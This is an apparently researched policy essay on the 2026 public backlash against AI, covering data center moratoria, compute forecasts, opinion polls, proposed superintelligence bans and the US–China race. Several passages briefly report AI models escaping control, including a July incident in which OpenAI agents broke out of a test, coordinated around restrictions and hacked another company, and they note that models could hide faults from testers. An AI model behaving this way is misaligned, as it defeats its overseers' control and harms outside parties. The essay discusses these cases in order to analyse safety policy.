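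Data Center Watch doesn't say how much of the $130 billion was blocked for good, and other counts don't give a clear answer. In the second quarter it found 45 projects worth $68 billion that were blocked or delayed, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). For the third quarter a different firm, Relae, counted only projects that community opposition stopped outright and found 16, worth $64 billion in total, as McLaren (2026) reports in *Data center cancellations double*. Comparing the two counts suggests that about a third of disrupted projects are stopped outright when measured by number, but nearly all when measured by value.

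Suppose half of the $130 billion was blocked and the other half delayed by a year. Suppose also that developers found new sites for half of the blocked projects, also losing a year, and that they spend each project's budget evenly over three years.

| Projects | Full cost | Spending lost in the first year | Lost in each of the next two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canceled for good | $32.5 billion | $10.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
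| Moved to another site | $32.5 billion | $10.8 billion | none |
| Delayed | $65 billion | $21.7 billion | none |
| Total | $130 billion | $43.3 billion | $10.8 billion |

The lost spending is about 7% of $600 billion in the first year and under 2% in each of the next two. The guess about how many projects are cancelled does not affect the first-year figure, because no money is spent that year on either delayed or cancelled projects. The guess about building time does affect it. The first-year loss would be 11% if projects took two years to build and about 4% if they took five. If the disruption lasted a full year at the average rate of the first two quarters, the loss would grow to about a fifth.

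Compute has been growing so quickly that losing even a fifth of it would set a company back only briefly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the compute companies use for experiments grows about threefold a year. At that rate, if compute falls in proportion to spending, a company that spends 7% less would be three to four weeks behind where it would have been, and one that spends a fifth less would be about two and a half months behind.

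The new governors could do more. Slade and colleagues count six winning candidates for governor who support a moratorium, and estimate that they threaten 41% of the country's data centers awaiting construction. If all of those projects were canceled and none moved elsewhere, companies would still fall only about six months behind. So far construction as a whole has not slowed. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* acknowledges the cancellations and moratoria but finds that starts are still rising steeply.

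### A forecast in which compute stops growing

To delay AI by years, a halt would have to stop compute from growing almost everywhere. In a forum comment from about March 2026, a member of the AI Futures Project estimated the effect of such a halt with the group's AI Futures Model. The comment uses the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the group's best-known member. The model forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones, including the automated coder, an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding, and later superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at practically everything.

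| Growth in compute | Automated coder | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

The stop in 2027 lengthens the wait from about three years to about twelve. In the model, ten times as much compute for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive, while a hundred times as much coding labor makes it only two or three times as productive. Experiment compute grows two- to threefold a year and coding labor 1.5- to twofold, so compute accounts for about 70% of the yearly growth in research productivity. Without growth in compute, algorithms improve at about half their normal speed on average over the next twelve years. Bigger training runs, which would have supplied about half of all progress, also stop, so overall progress runs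 at about a quarter of its normal speed.

A stop in 2029 delays the automated coder by only about a year, because companies would already own two more years' worth of chips and would be close to the milestone. But the stop makes the next stage three times as long. Once AI does the coding, companies have far more code than they can test, so compute for experiments limits their progress. In the model, coding labor alone can raise research productivity at most fifteenfold.

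No proposed moratorium comes close to the model's assumption, because permits already granted, new chips in old buildings and sites abroad would all keep compute growing. The model's date cannot be met either. It is December 2026 and no national halt can begin within weeks, so the 2039 forecast describes a policy that nobody adopted in time.

Progress in 2026 also makes the default forecast of 2030 seem too late. By the end of the year, AI models were writing most of the code at the leading companies. If the automated coder would otherwise arrive in 2028, a stop in early 2027 would probably delay it by about a year rather than nine, because the stop would come a little over a year before it, as the 2029 stop does in the model. AI could also make research less dependent on compute by choosing better experiments and so learning more from the same chips. The comment's estimate of 70% leaves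 such improvements out. The comment suggests that this kind of automation and the growing shortage of compute for experiments may roughly cancel out, but gives no calculation.

A late halt to data center construction would do little to delay automated coding, but it could lengthen the period afterward, when AI systems do much of the research on their successors. Slowing that period may matter more for reducing the risk of losing control of AI.

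### What the extra time would be for

Capability restraint means deliberately slowing, capping or pausing the development of more powerful AI. Carlsmith makes a detailed case for it in an essay in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). At each stage of development, researchers need time to make sure that the next, more capable systems won't escape control, and it could be catastrophic if companies move on before the researchers are ready. Carlsmith argues that anyone who admits this could happen but rejects restraint is in effect planning for humanity to die in those cases.

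Delay also has a downside, because safe and very capable AI might prevent other deaths and disasters. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of delay would easily achieve that, because researchers would start with the easiest problems, but doubts that this would continue for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Carlsmith cites, counts only the interests of people alive today and supports a shorter delay of a few years at most, once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe.

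This calculation assumes that a pause binds every developer and that governments start and end it for good reasons. Real pauses will fall short of this, and Carlsmith's main worry about them is that enforcing one worldwide could concentrate power. Carlsmith also wants restraint to respond to evidence, with regulators setting a standard for each new level of capability and letting developers proceed once they meet it, rather than imposing one long pause.

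Data center moratoria, by contrast, end on a schedule. New York's pause will end within a year whatever researchers have learned by then, and LD 307's would have ended in November 2027. Neither gives a company any reason to show that its models are safe, because doing so wouldn't get it a permit. Moratoria do suit Carlsmith's purpose in one respect, because large data centers are hard to hide. Carlsmith thinks restraint should focus on compute partly because its supply chain and buildings are easier to monitor than algorithms. A construction halt also leaves researchers free to work on safety with the chips their company already has.

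Safety research might not get those chips. Carlsmith expects AI systems to do much of this research, because human researchers are few and slow. A company short of compute has to choose between safety research, its next model and its customers, and a moratorium does not influence that choice. A law could, for example by requiring companies to reserve part of their compute for safety research, but the moratoria of 2026 included no such requirement.

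Other uses of a pause need much more time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think present-day humans can't solve the alignment problem, want to use a pause to enhance human intelligence until people can. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it depends on changes to biological brains. A one-year pause on permits would do almost nothing for that plan. A short pause would be more useful to people who expect AI systems to do the safety research soon, and most useful once those systems are good enough to do it.

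### Whether progress would pile up during a halt

A pause could also make the next step more dangerous, an argument usually called the overhang problem. Suppose that during a two-year pause, chip makers design better chips, investors hold on to their money, and researchers find more efficient ways to train models. When the pause ends, a company combines all of this in one enormous training run. It skips the intermediate models, so it misses the chance to find their faults while they are still weak enough to control. Carlsmith adds that the rest of society would have to adapt to a sudden jump instead of to each model in turn.

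The strength of this objection depends on what a government bans. If it banned large training runs but let companies keep building data centers, they could use all their new chips as soon as the ban ended. If compute tripled every year, they would have nine times as much after a two-year ban as when it began. A ban on construction would leave much less new compute ready to use, because companies would still have to build, connect and equip new sites after it ended, which takes a year or more.

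Fewer unused ideas would pile up too, because a construction ban doesn't stop anyone from training models. A company that found a more efficient method would use it immediately on the chips it had, and the public would see better models throughout the pause. The ideas left over would be those that work only at a scale nobody had been able to try. Those could still cause a jump in capabilities after the pause, but a smaller one than if all training had stopped.

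A less common worry is that a shortage of compute would push researchers toward a new kind of AI that needs less of it and is less well understood by safety researchers. But the companies are already looking for such alternatives, and most of the candidates would also run better with more chips. A shortage would probably increase the effort put into this search but reduce the number of experiments each researcher can run, and it is hard to say which effect would matter more.

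The effect of a pause also depends on how long it lasts and how it ends. During a one-year pause with a known end date, developers can buy land, sign power contracts and order equipment, then start building as soon as it ends. That would recover some of the lost time and produce a small rush, but probably not a dangerous one. A long national halt that a new president suddenly canceled would be riskier, because more money and more untested methods would have built up. Lifting the halt in steps, with safety tests between them, would reduce that danger.

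## The gap between public grievances and the causes of catastrophic risk

A halt to data center construction would at least affect something that frontier AI needs, but most of what people dislike about AI is further from the danger. This gap is the basis of the mismatch argument. People are angry about electricity bills, water, jobs, children's use of chatbots and low-quality AI content online. A catastrophe would come from AI systems that escape control, from misuse or from a seizure of power. Politicians respond to the anger they see, so they will pass laws about bills and chatbots while the companies carry on with the dangerous work.

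According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, AI policy commentator Anton Leicht worries that a popular movement that tries to address everyone's concerns will end up neglecting the risk of extinction. He also thinks that causes that attract popular support, such as data-center moratoria, don't necessarily make good policy.

### What people fear depends on how pollsters ask

Concern about AI catastrophe is lowest when people have to choose between fears. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that works on public awareness of AI risks, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Transformer reports that extinction came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. About 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about jobs. Yet *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach,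 Scala et al., 2025) puts concern about losing control of AI at around 60% too, citing several polls, including Seismic's. Loss of control may be easier to believe in than extinction, but people also seem to worry about it much more when a pollster asks about it alone.

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which messages would make Americans more likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, 1,063 people saw four short messages about AI at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times. The 18 messages covered six themes. Jobs ranked first, children second and extinction last, although adults under 25 ranked extinction fourth. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so people may find a catastrophe easier to imagine if it involves a familiar weapon. The method only measures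 how messages compare with each other, and each theme had only three messages, so one odd line about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental-health theme.

In a much larger survey by Anthropic, 64% of Americans feared job loss, 56% feared relying on AI to think for them and 52% feared misinformation. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent* reports that YouGov polled 51,993 people aged 16 and over for the survey in November and December 2025. But when Clearer Thinking, a group that runs psychology studies, asked people in October 2025 to rate 16 fears, authoritarian control was among the top three, along with misinformation and scams. Authoritarian control is close to a seizure of power, so the leading fears aren't all about everyday life.

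Many more people express concern about catastrophe when pollsters ask about it directly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI agents acting on their own. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports another September survey, of 2,140 adults. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

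Voters who expect AI to cause human extinction rarely treat it as a voting issue. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 25% thought so but did not rank AI among their top two issues. The remaining 2% or so make up roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who ranked AI in their top two.

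The share of people who cite everyday grievances also depends on how pollsters ask. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that in Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% cited electricity costs as a reason to oppose a local data center and 64% cited water. Each share was far lower when Gallup asked an open question, so Quinnipiac probably offered a list of reasons.

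People also want regulation to put safety first when nobody mentions catastrophe. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal favored either safety or innovation, was enforced by either governments or companies, and was either national or international. Respondents chose proposals that favored safety 12 percentage points more often than those that favored innovation, about four times the effect of either other feature, and left-right politics made no difference. However, the proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so "safety" may have meant secure jobs or fair policing to many respondents. The result suggests that voters wouldn't punish a politician for strict rules on frontier AI, but it doesn't show that they want such rules.

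So people do care about catastrophe, but they organize around other things. According to Transformer, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended a March 2026 protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. By then, hundreds of local groups were fighting data centers.

### Whether politicians respond only to the anger they see

Politicians respond to hostility that threatens their seats, as Governor Shapiro's reversal showed, but they seem to respond much less to other opinions. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) studied public consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States. The governments received 510, 73 and 326 comments respectively, and the study found little sign that officials used them. The American consultation was about models that anyone can download, which matters for misuse, but a few hundred comments are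 too few to threaten a minister's seat. If this is typical, even very wide support for testing frontier models will achieve little until it affects how people vote.

But politicians can also use a popular complaint to act on worries of their own. The moratorium bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez is about data centers, but its first finding is that experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophic consequences from AI (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). According to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the bill would also restrict chip exports to countries without laws against existential risks. The mismatch argument depends on politicians not combining demands about catastrophe with popular ones in this way.

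### Eight demands and three kinds of catastrophe

The last step of the argument is that measures aimed at public grievances would miss the danger. How true this is varies greatly by demand. The table gives a rough judgment of the effect each demand would have if a government adopted and enforced it.

| Demand | Loss of control | Misuse | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center halt | Short delay | Almost nothing | Slightly worse |
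| Electricity-price rules | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| School bans on AI | Almost nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Child-safety rules for chatbots | Helps a little if they require testing | Helps a little | Slightly worse if they require identity checks |
| Protection against layoffs | Helps a lot if it covers programmers at AI companies | Nothing | Helps if it covers soldiers, police and officials |
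| Company liability | Helps somewhat | Helps | Nothing |
| Testing before release | Helps somewhat | Helps a lot | Very little |
| Ban on superintelligence | Helps a lot | Helps somewhat | Could help or hurt |

At the 2026 rate of blocked projects, opposition to data centers delays frontier AI by weeks or months. That delay may slightly reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but people could still misuse existing models, and the companies that already own the most compute would gain an advantage. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would go further than the state pauses because it also bans upgrades, so companies couldn't put new chips in old buildings. The bill would give the industry a reason to want a safety law, because only such a law would end the halt. But the law only has to stop companies "from releasing harmful products into the world," so Congress could end the halt without restricting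 a dangerous model that a company keeps for its own research.

Under the same bill, new or upgraded data centers must not raise consumers' utility bills, must use union labor and must have local approval (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section*, 2026). The rule on utility bills wouldn't affect which models a company trains. On its own, it might speed up construction, because fewer neighbors would object.

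School bans would leave AI companies with fewer young users but wouldn't change the models. They might slowly lower the risk of catastrophe, because humans will be worse at supervising AI if many people lose the ability to think without it, as the majority in Anthropic's survey feared. But that loss would take decades, and many people who worry about catastrophe expect it sooner.

Child-safety rules for chatbots would reduce the risk of catastrophe only if they required more than an age limit. Requiring companies to verify their users' identities would make it harder to get help with a weapon anonymously, but it would also create a record of who asks what, which would be useful to anyone planning to seize power. Requiring tests of how chatbots treat distressed teenagers would do more good, because the government would need to hire inspectors, who could later test for other dangers.

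Protection against layoffs responds to a growing fear. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of adults expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024. Broad protection would slow the adoption of AI and reduce developers' income a little, but protecting two kinds of job would matter much more for catastrophic risk. The first is software engineering. Jain reports that voters oppose bans on automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing. If a ban on automating software engineering covered AI companies, it would restrict the use of AI to build better AI, which is central to the fear of losing control. The second is work in the army, police and civil service, because people in those jobs can refuse to take part in a coup. Most people who want job protection probably have neither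 of these in mind.

Making companies liable for harm would help against both misuse and loss of control. A developer has a reason to build better safeguards if it has to pay when someone uses its model to attack a hospital, or when its models break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July. But a company can't lose more than everything it owns, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent a disaster that kills a billion people than one that kills a million. Liability would do nothing against a seizure of power, since whoever succeeded would control the courts.

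Compulsory testing before release probably has very wide support. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development." Testing works best against misuse, because outsiders usually can't use a model until its developer releases it. It is weaker against loss of control, because a model might hide its faults from testers or do harm before release. The July breach, for example, began inside OpenAI, where a rule about releases wouldn't apply. Testing does very little against a seizure of power, because a president or the head of a company could use a model that was never meant for release.

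### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The demand that comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk is a ban on superintelligence. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to impose one. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites the OpenAI breach, in which more than 1,000 AI agents coordinated to get around the company's restrictions, and the use of AI to create new viruses. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

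The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. The department would monitor frontier models for dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty." Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that employees of several leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill.

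Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would outlaw models already in use. The bill bans any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Its sponsors said in September that current models can automate such research. The ban also covers developing, possessing or funding such a system, and using it inside a company.

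For someone worried about loss of control, this breadth is the bill's main advantage, because a ban that applies inside companies covers work that a rule about releases would miss. But the objection still matters. If nearly every frontier model breaks the law on the day it takes effect, the government must either shut down much of the industry or leave some violations unpunished, and officials under pressure would probably enforce the law selectively or not at all. The bill's effect on the risk of a seizure of power is also uncertain, because the ban covers the systems a would-be dictator would need, but a president would appoint the head of the department that supervises those systems.

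The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress of 2026, and President Trump, who opposes slowing AI, could veto it in the next one. In November, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against AI that repeatedly improves itself, and suggested that some Republicans might support it. That is plausible, since Sanders and Steve Bannon already agree about data centers (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). More than half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026).

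### What nuclear technology suggests

Public opposition to nuclear technology affected power plants more than weapons, even though weapons could kill far more people. Protesters in the 1970s and 1980s helped to stop the construction of new reactors in the United States, although rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand probably mattered more. Meanwhile, the world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing, to a peak of around 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Even the campaign against weapons did best where people could see the harm. Fear of radioactive fallout in milk helped to bring about the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, but the superpowers continued testing underground. People did fear nuclear war, and still do. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55% picked it as one of the most likely causes of human extinction, more than picked climate change or a pandemic.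 But governments built the weapons in secret and didn't need a local board's permission. The comparison with AI fails because power plants and warheads came from largely separate programs, so canceling a plant didn't affect the arsenal. An AI company's popular chatbot and its most dangerous model may be the same model, so limits on the chatbot can also restrict the dangerous model. Trippenbach and colleagues also point out that campaigners against the bomb could draw on memories of Hiroshima and the firebombed cities of the Second World War, while nobody has comparable memories of an AI catastrophe.

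### Whether anger about everyday harms can lead to rules about catastrophe

One reply to the mismatch argument is that the grievances and the danger have the same cause. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that issues such as jobs, surveillance and data centers are "symptoms" of a few billionaire investors and executives gathering enormous power without being accountable to anyone. Many people seem to share that suspicion, since 74% of respondents to Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

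But when a public grievance and a catastrophic risk share a cause, addressing the grievance reduces the risk only if the remedy acts on that cause. Liability and disclosure laws make companies more accountable for everything they do, while a rule about electricity bills makes them accountable only for their effect on those bills. Accountability also doesn't solve the technical problem, because a company that did exactly what voters wanted could still train a model with goals nobody intended. Voters might even want it to move faster, since 48% of respondents in Anthropic's survey ranked curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI.

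Another reply is that everyday harms can lead people to worry about catastrophic risk. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, calls this taking "side roads." Trippenbach and colleagues make the most detailed case for it. Their main example is the public reaction to the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until those stories spread in August 2025. Legislators who respond to such cases might require testing before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. The precedent is environmental policy, in which separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy security grew into a single agenda.

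Trippenbach and colleagues concede that this method could stall at age limits or parental controls, which calm the public without giving regulators new powers. Their message test can't show whether the method works, because it measured which messages people found compelling, not whether a parent who signs a petition about chatbots later supports limits on frontier models. That parent might equally lose interest once Congress had dealt with chatbots. Senator Sanders's move from a data center bill in March to a superintelligence ban in September looks like the predicted path, but his worry about catastrophe probably came first, and data centers offered a popular way to act on it. Transformer reports that he met Yudkowsky and Soares, two of the best-known people warning of extinction, in February.

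Alarm about catastrophe itself could also become widespread, and events may do more to spread it than any message. The poll in which only 6% of voters put AI in their top two issues took place before the July breach. By September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Jain compares this to abortion, where polls didn't show how badly ending the constitutional right would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worries that only a crisis would make voters treat AI as a priority.

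The alarm may also spread on only one side of politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If that continues, laws against catastrophic risk will have wide support in one party and much less in the other, which will make them harder to pass and easier to repeal.

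## Whether slowing AI in democracies helps less cautious rivals

American voters can punish only American politicians, and the laws they demand mostly bind American companies. Opponents of AI restrictions therefore argue that slowing AI in the United States would help less cautious rivals. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, writes in the Washington Examiner article *America’s AI doomers are doing Beijing’s work* (2026), "A moratorium does not pause AI. It pauses American AI."

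Some people argue that a public backlash would make catastrophe more likely because it would restrain AI companies only in countries where voters can punish the government. Companies elsewhere would carry on, and some or all of the lead in AI would pass to less careful developers. The rival they have in mind is nearly always China.

People usually present the argument that slowing AI in democracies helps less cautious rivals as a single claim, but it assumes both that China would not slow down and that Chinese developers are less careful. Many versions add that a narrow lead makes everyone hurry, and that models anyone can download spread faster while the leading companies pause. Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others.

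### Whether China would slow down too

Chinese respondents were much more enthusiastic about AI than Americans in the 2024 Ipsos survey that commenters discuss under *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*. Only 15% of Chinese respondents said AI products did not excite them, compared with 55% of Americans. In China, 62% thought AI would make their jobs better. Ipsos left China out of its 2025 edition, so this comparison predates the American backlash. It is also a poor guide to views on superintelligence, since someone can enjoy a chatbot and still not want a race. Some Chinese respondents may also have hesitated to criticize a technology that their government promotes.

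Protesters in China can probably keep a facility out of their city, but they are unlikely to stop a national program. In 2013 the city of Jiangmen canceled a uranium-processing plant within days of a street protest, but the country went on building nuclear reactors. Opposition to AI has had a similarly limited effect so far. When taxi drivers in Wuhan complained in 2024 that Baidu's driverless cars were taking their work, Baidu kept expanding the service.

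The Chinese government's own fears matter more. ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026) reports that both countries voiced concern about AI's risks in September. Leamer complains that Senator Sanders shared a stage with two academics affiliated with the Chinese Communist Party to warn that AI is an existential threat, and sees this as evidence that American socialists and Beijing want the same thing. The academics' appearance could equally mean that people close to the Party are worried about losing control of AI. But Chinese companies have kept investing so far. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

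### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates put Chinese models seven or eight months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that they have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

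Other measures suggested the gap was closing during the summer. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models performed 6% worse than American ones in June, after an average shortfall of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Converting that percentage into a lag in months would require knowing how fast scores were rising.

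The evidence from the autumn is less clear. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported in late October that the newest model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By December 4, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026), it was 11 to 12 points behind the best American models on the same firm's index. If both reports are right, the American companies pulled well ahead in about six weeks. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that the gap could grow to as much as nine months.

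The size of the American lead also depends on the skill being measured. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a 2026 blog post by scaling01, counts 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for an earlier model, Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British and American testing institutes found the same model far behind on hacking. Hacking matters more for catastrophic risk than most of the skills companies report at launch. These comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the real American lead may be larger.

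### Chips and copying

Leamer argues that if Virginia or Texas turns away a data center, Inner Mongolia or Guizhou will willingly take the electricity demand instead. China has the power to do this. In 2025 it added generating capacity equal to 40% of the American grid, by Leamer's figures, and its local governments cut electricity bills by up to half for AI data centers that use Chinese chips. But China is short of advanced chips, and refusing a building permit in Virginia doesn't increase China's supply of them.

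Chinese developers have made up for the shortage partly by renting chips abroad. American export rules long restricted which chips Chinese companies could import, but the companies could still use Nvidia chips in data centers in countries such as Malaysia. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 now requires licenses for giving Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

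They also learn from American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on answers from a more capable one. This costs far less than discovering everything again. OpenAI and Anthropic have been getting better at blocking distillation. According to an anonymous source in The Business Times, this is partly why Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, missed its November date for releasing GLM-5.5, and the chip rule could push the release into 2027.

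The dependence is easy to overstate. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites analysts who say that greater efficiency also helped them catch up. In the same week that the delay came to light, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that it says performs as well as models three or four times the size. The chip rule is also only weeks old, and the forecasts of delay come from people at or near companies that would like Washington to relax it.

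### What a domestic delay does to the lead

If a backlash delays US companies by *d* months and a rival by a fraction *f* of that, a US lead of *L* months becomes *L* − *d*(1 − *f*) months.

Epoch AI's average gives *L* = 7. The earlier estimates of the effect of blocked construction give two values for *d*: about two and a half months for a year of local opposition at the rate of early 2026, and about six months if the governors who support moratoria canceled every project awaiting construction in their states.

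| Domestic delay | Lead left if none of it reaches China (*f* = 0) | Lead left if half does (*f* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 4.5 months | 5.75 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 4 months |

A seven-month delay would erase the American lead if none of the delay also slowed the rival country, and a 14-month delay would erase it if half did. The local opposition of 2026 would therefore shorten the lead without ending it, and only the harshest version of the governors' plans would bring the two countries nearly level.

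Nobody has measured *f*. Distillation raises it, because a company that learns from American models has less to copy when those models improve more slowly. *f* also depends on the kind of restriction. A construction halt doesn't stop American companies from releasing their best models, so Chinese developers can keep learning from those models. A law requiring a few months of testing before each public release would delay the copying as well.

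If American companies sold fewer chips at home and more reached Chinese developers, *f* could even be negative, meaning the delay would speed up the rival. The November rule makes that less likely. According to The Business Times, Asian data centers have started looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting one of Nvidia's advanced chips fell 7% between the end of October and late November. An American company that can't build in Ohio could rent the capacity that Moonshot loses, which would shorten the domestic delay.

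Chip policy can also change the American lead by more than the backlash does. If Moonshot's next major model arrived six months late, as the company fears, and other Chinese developers were delayed as much, the lead would grow from seven months to about 13. That six-month gain is more than a year of local opposition would take away, even if none of the American delay slowed Chinese developers too. Washington could therefore offset a domestic slowdown if it kept the export rules, which it has loosened and tightened several times.

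### Whether Chinese developers are less careful

On misuse, the evidence mostly supports the claim that rivals are less cautious. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a Z.AI model, would help develop software that exploits security flaws, and that it refused fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 also assisted with offensive hacking operations without pushback. However, GLM-5.2 was harder to trick than other downloadable Chinese models.

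Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CAISI points out that whoever does so can get around the safeguards, however good they were originally. An American company that published the weights of its best model would create the same problem, so part of what looks like Chinese carelessness comes from the decision to publish. American companies that keep their models on their own servers can watch for abuse and cut off accounts.

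These tests measure what a model will help a user do. They give little information about whether its developer could keep control of a much more capable system, and the American record on control is not reassuring. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked another company. Chinese developers may be worse at keeping control, or may not have had models capable enough to try something similar. For someone mainly worried about loss of control, whether the leader is ready for what it builds matters more than which country leads. A shorter American lead therefore does harm mainly if American companies would have used the extra time to be careful.

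Whether slowing AI in democracies makes a seizure of power more likely depends on who people fear would seize it. An authoritarian government with the strongest AI could make its own rule permanent and might threaten other countries. But a long American lead also gives one president or a few executives more power, and a close rival could help check them.

### Freely released models

Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. That gap is shorter than China's average lag, and the most capable open models are now mostly Chinese.

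A pause by the leading companies doesn't make these models arrive any sooner. If a downloadable model that can help design a virus would have come out in June, it still comes out in June, or later if its developers were learning from the paused companies' models. But a pause does shorten the four-month head start, when companies and governments can use a stronger model than any attacker can download, for example to find and repair security flaws. A delay of two and a half months that didn't affect the open developers would cut the head start to six weeks.

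A longer pause could also speed up the spread. Customers who want the best available model would switch to downloadable ones once those caught up, and the developers of those models would gain money, users and feedback. A head start helps only if someone uses it for defense, and it doesn't help against a danger with no quick fix, such as a new virus that infects people.

### Whether a narrow lead makes everyone hurry

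Two countries that are equally advanced in AI may both cut corners, and governments already cite the rivalry as a reason to build faster. But a lead doesn't remove the danger, because a country far behind has its own reason to take risks. Game theory, the mathematical study of how rational players respond to each other, can show when each pressure is stronger.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each either race toward superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A state that pauses moves more slowly but can still get there first, and if it does, the result is always safe. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe is worth −*C*, where *C* can be larger than 1 because extinction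 may be far worse than losing a race.

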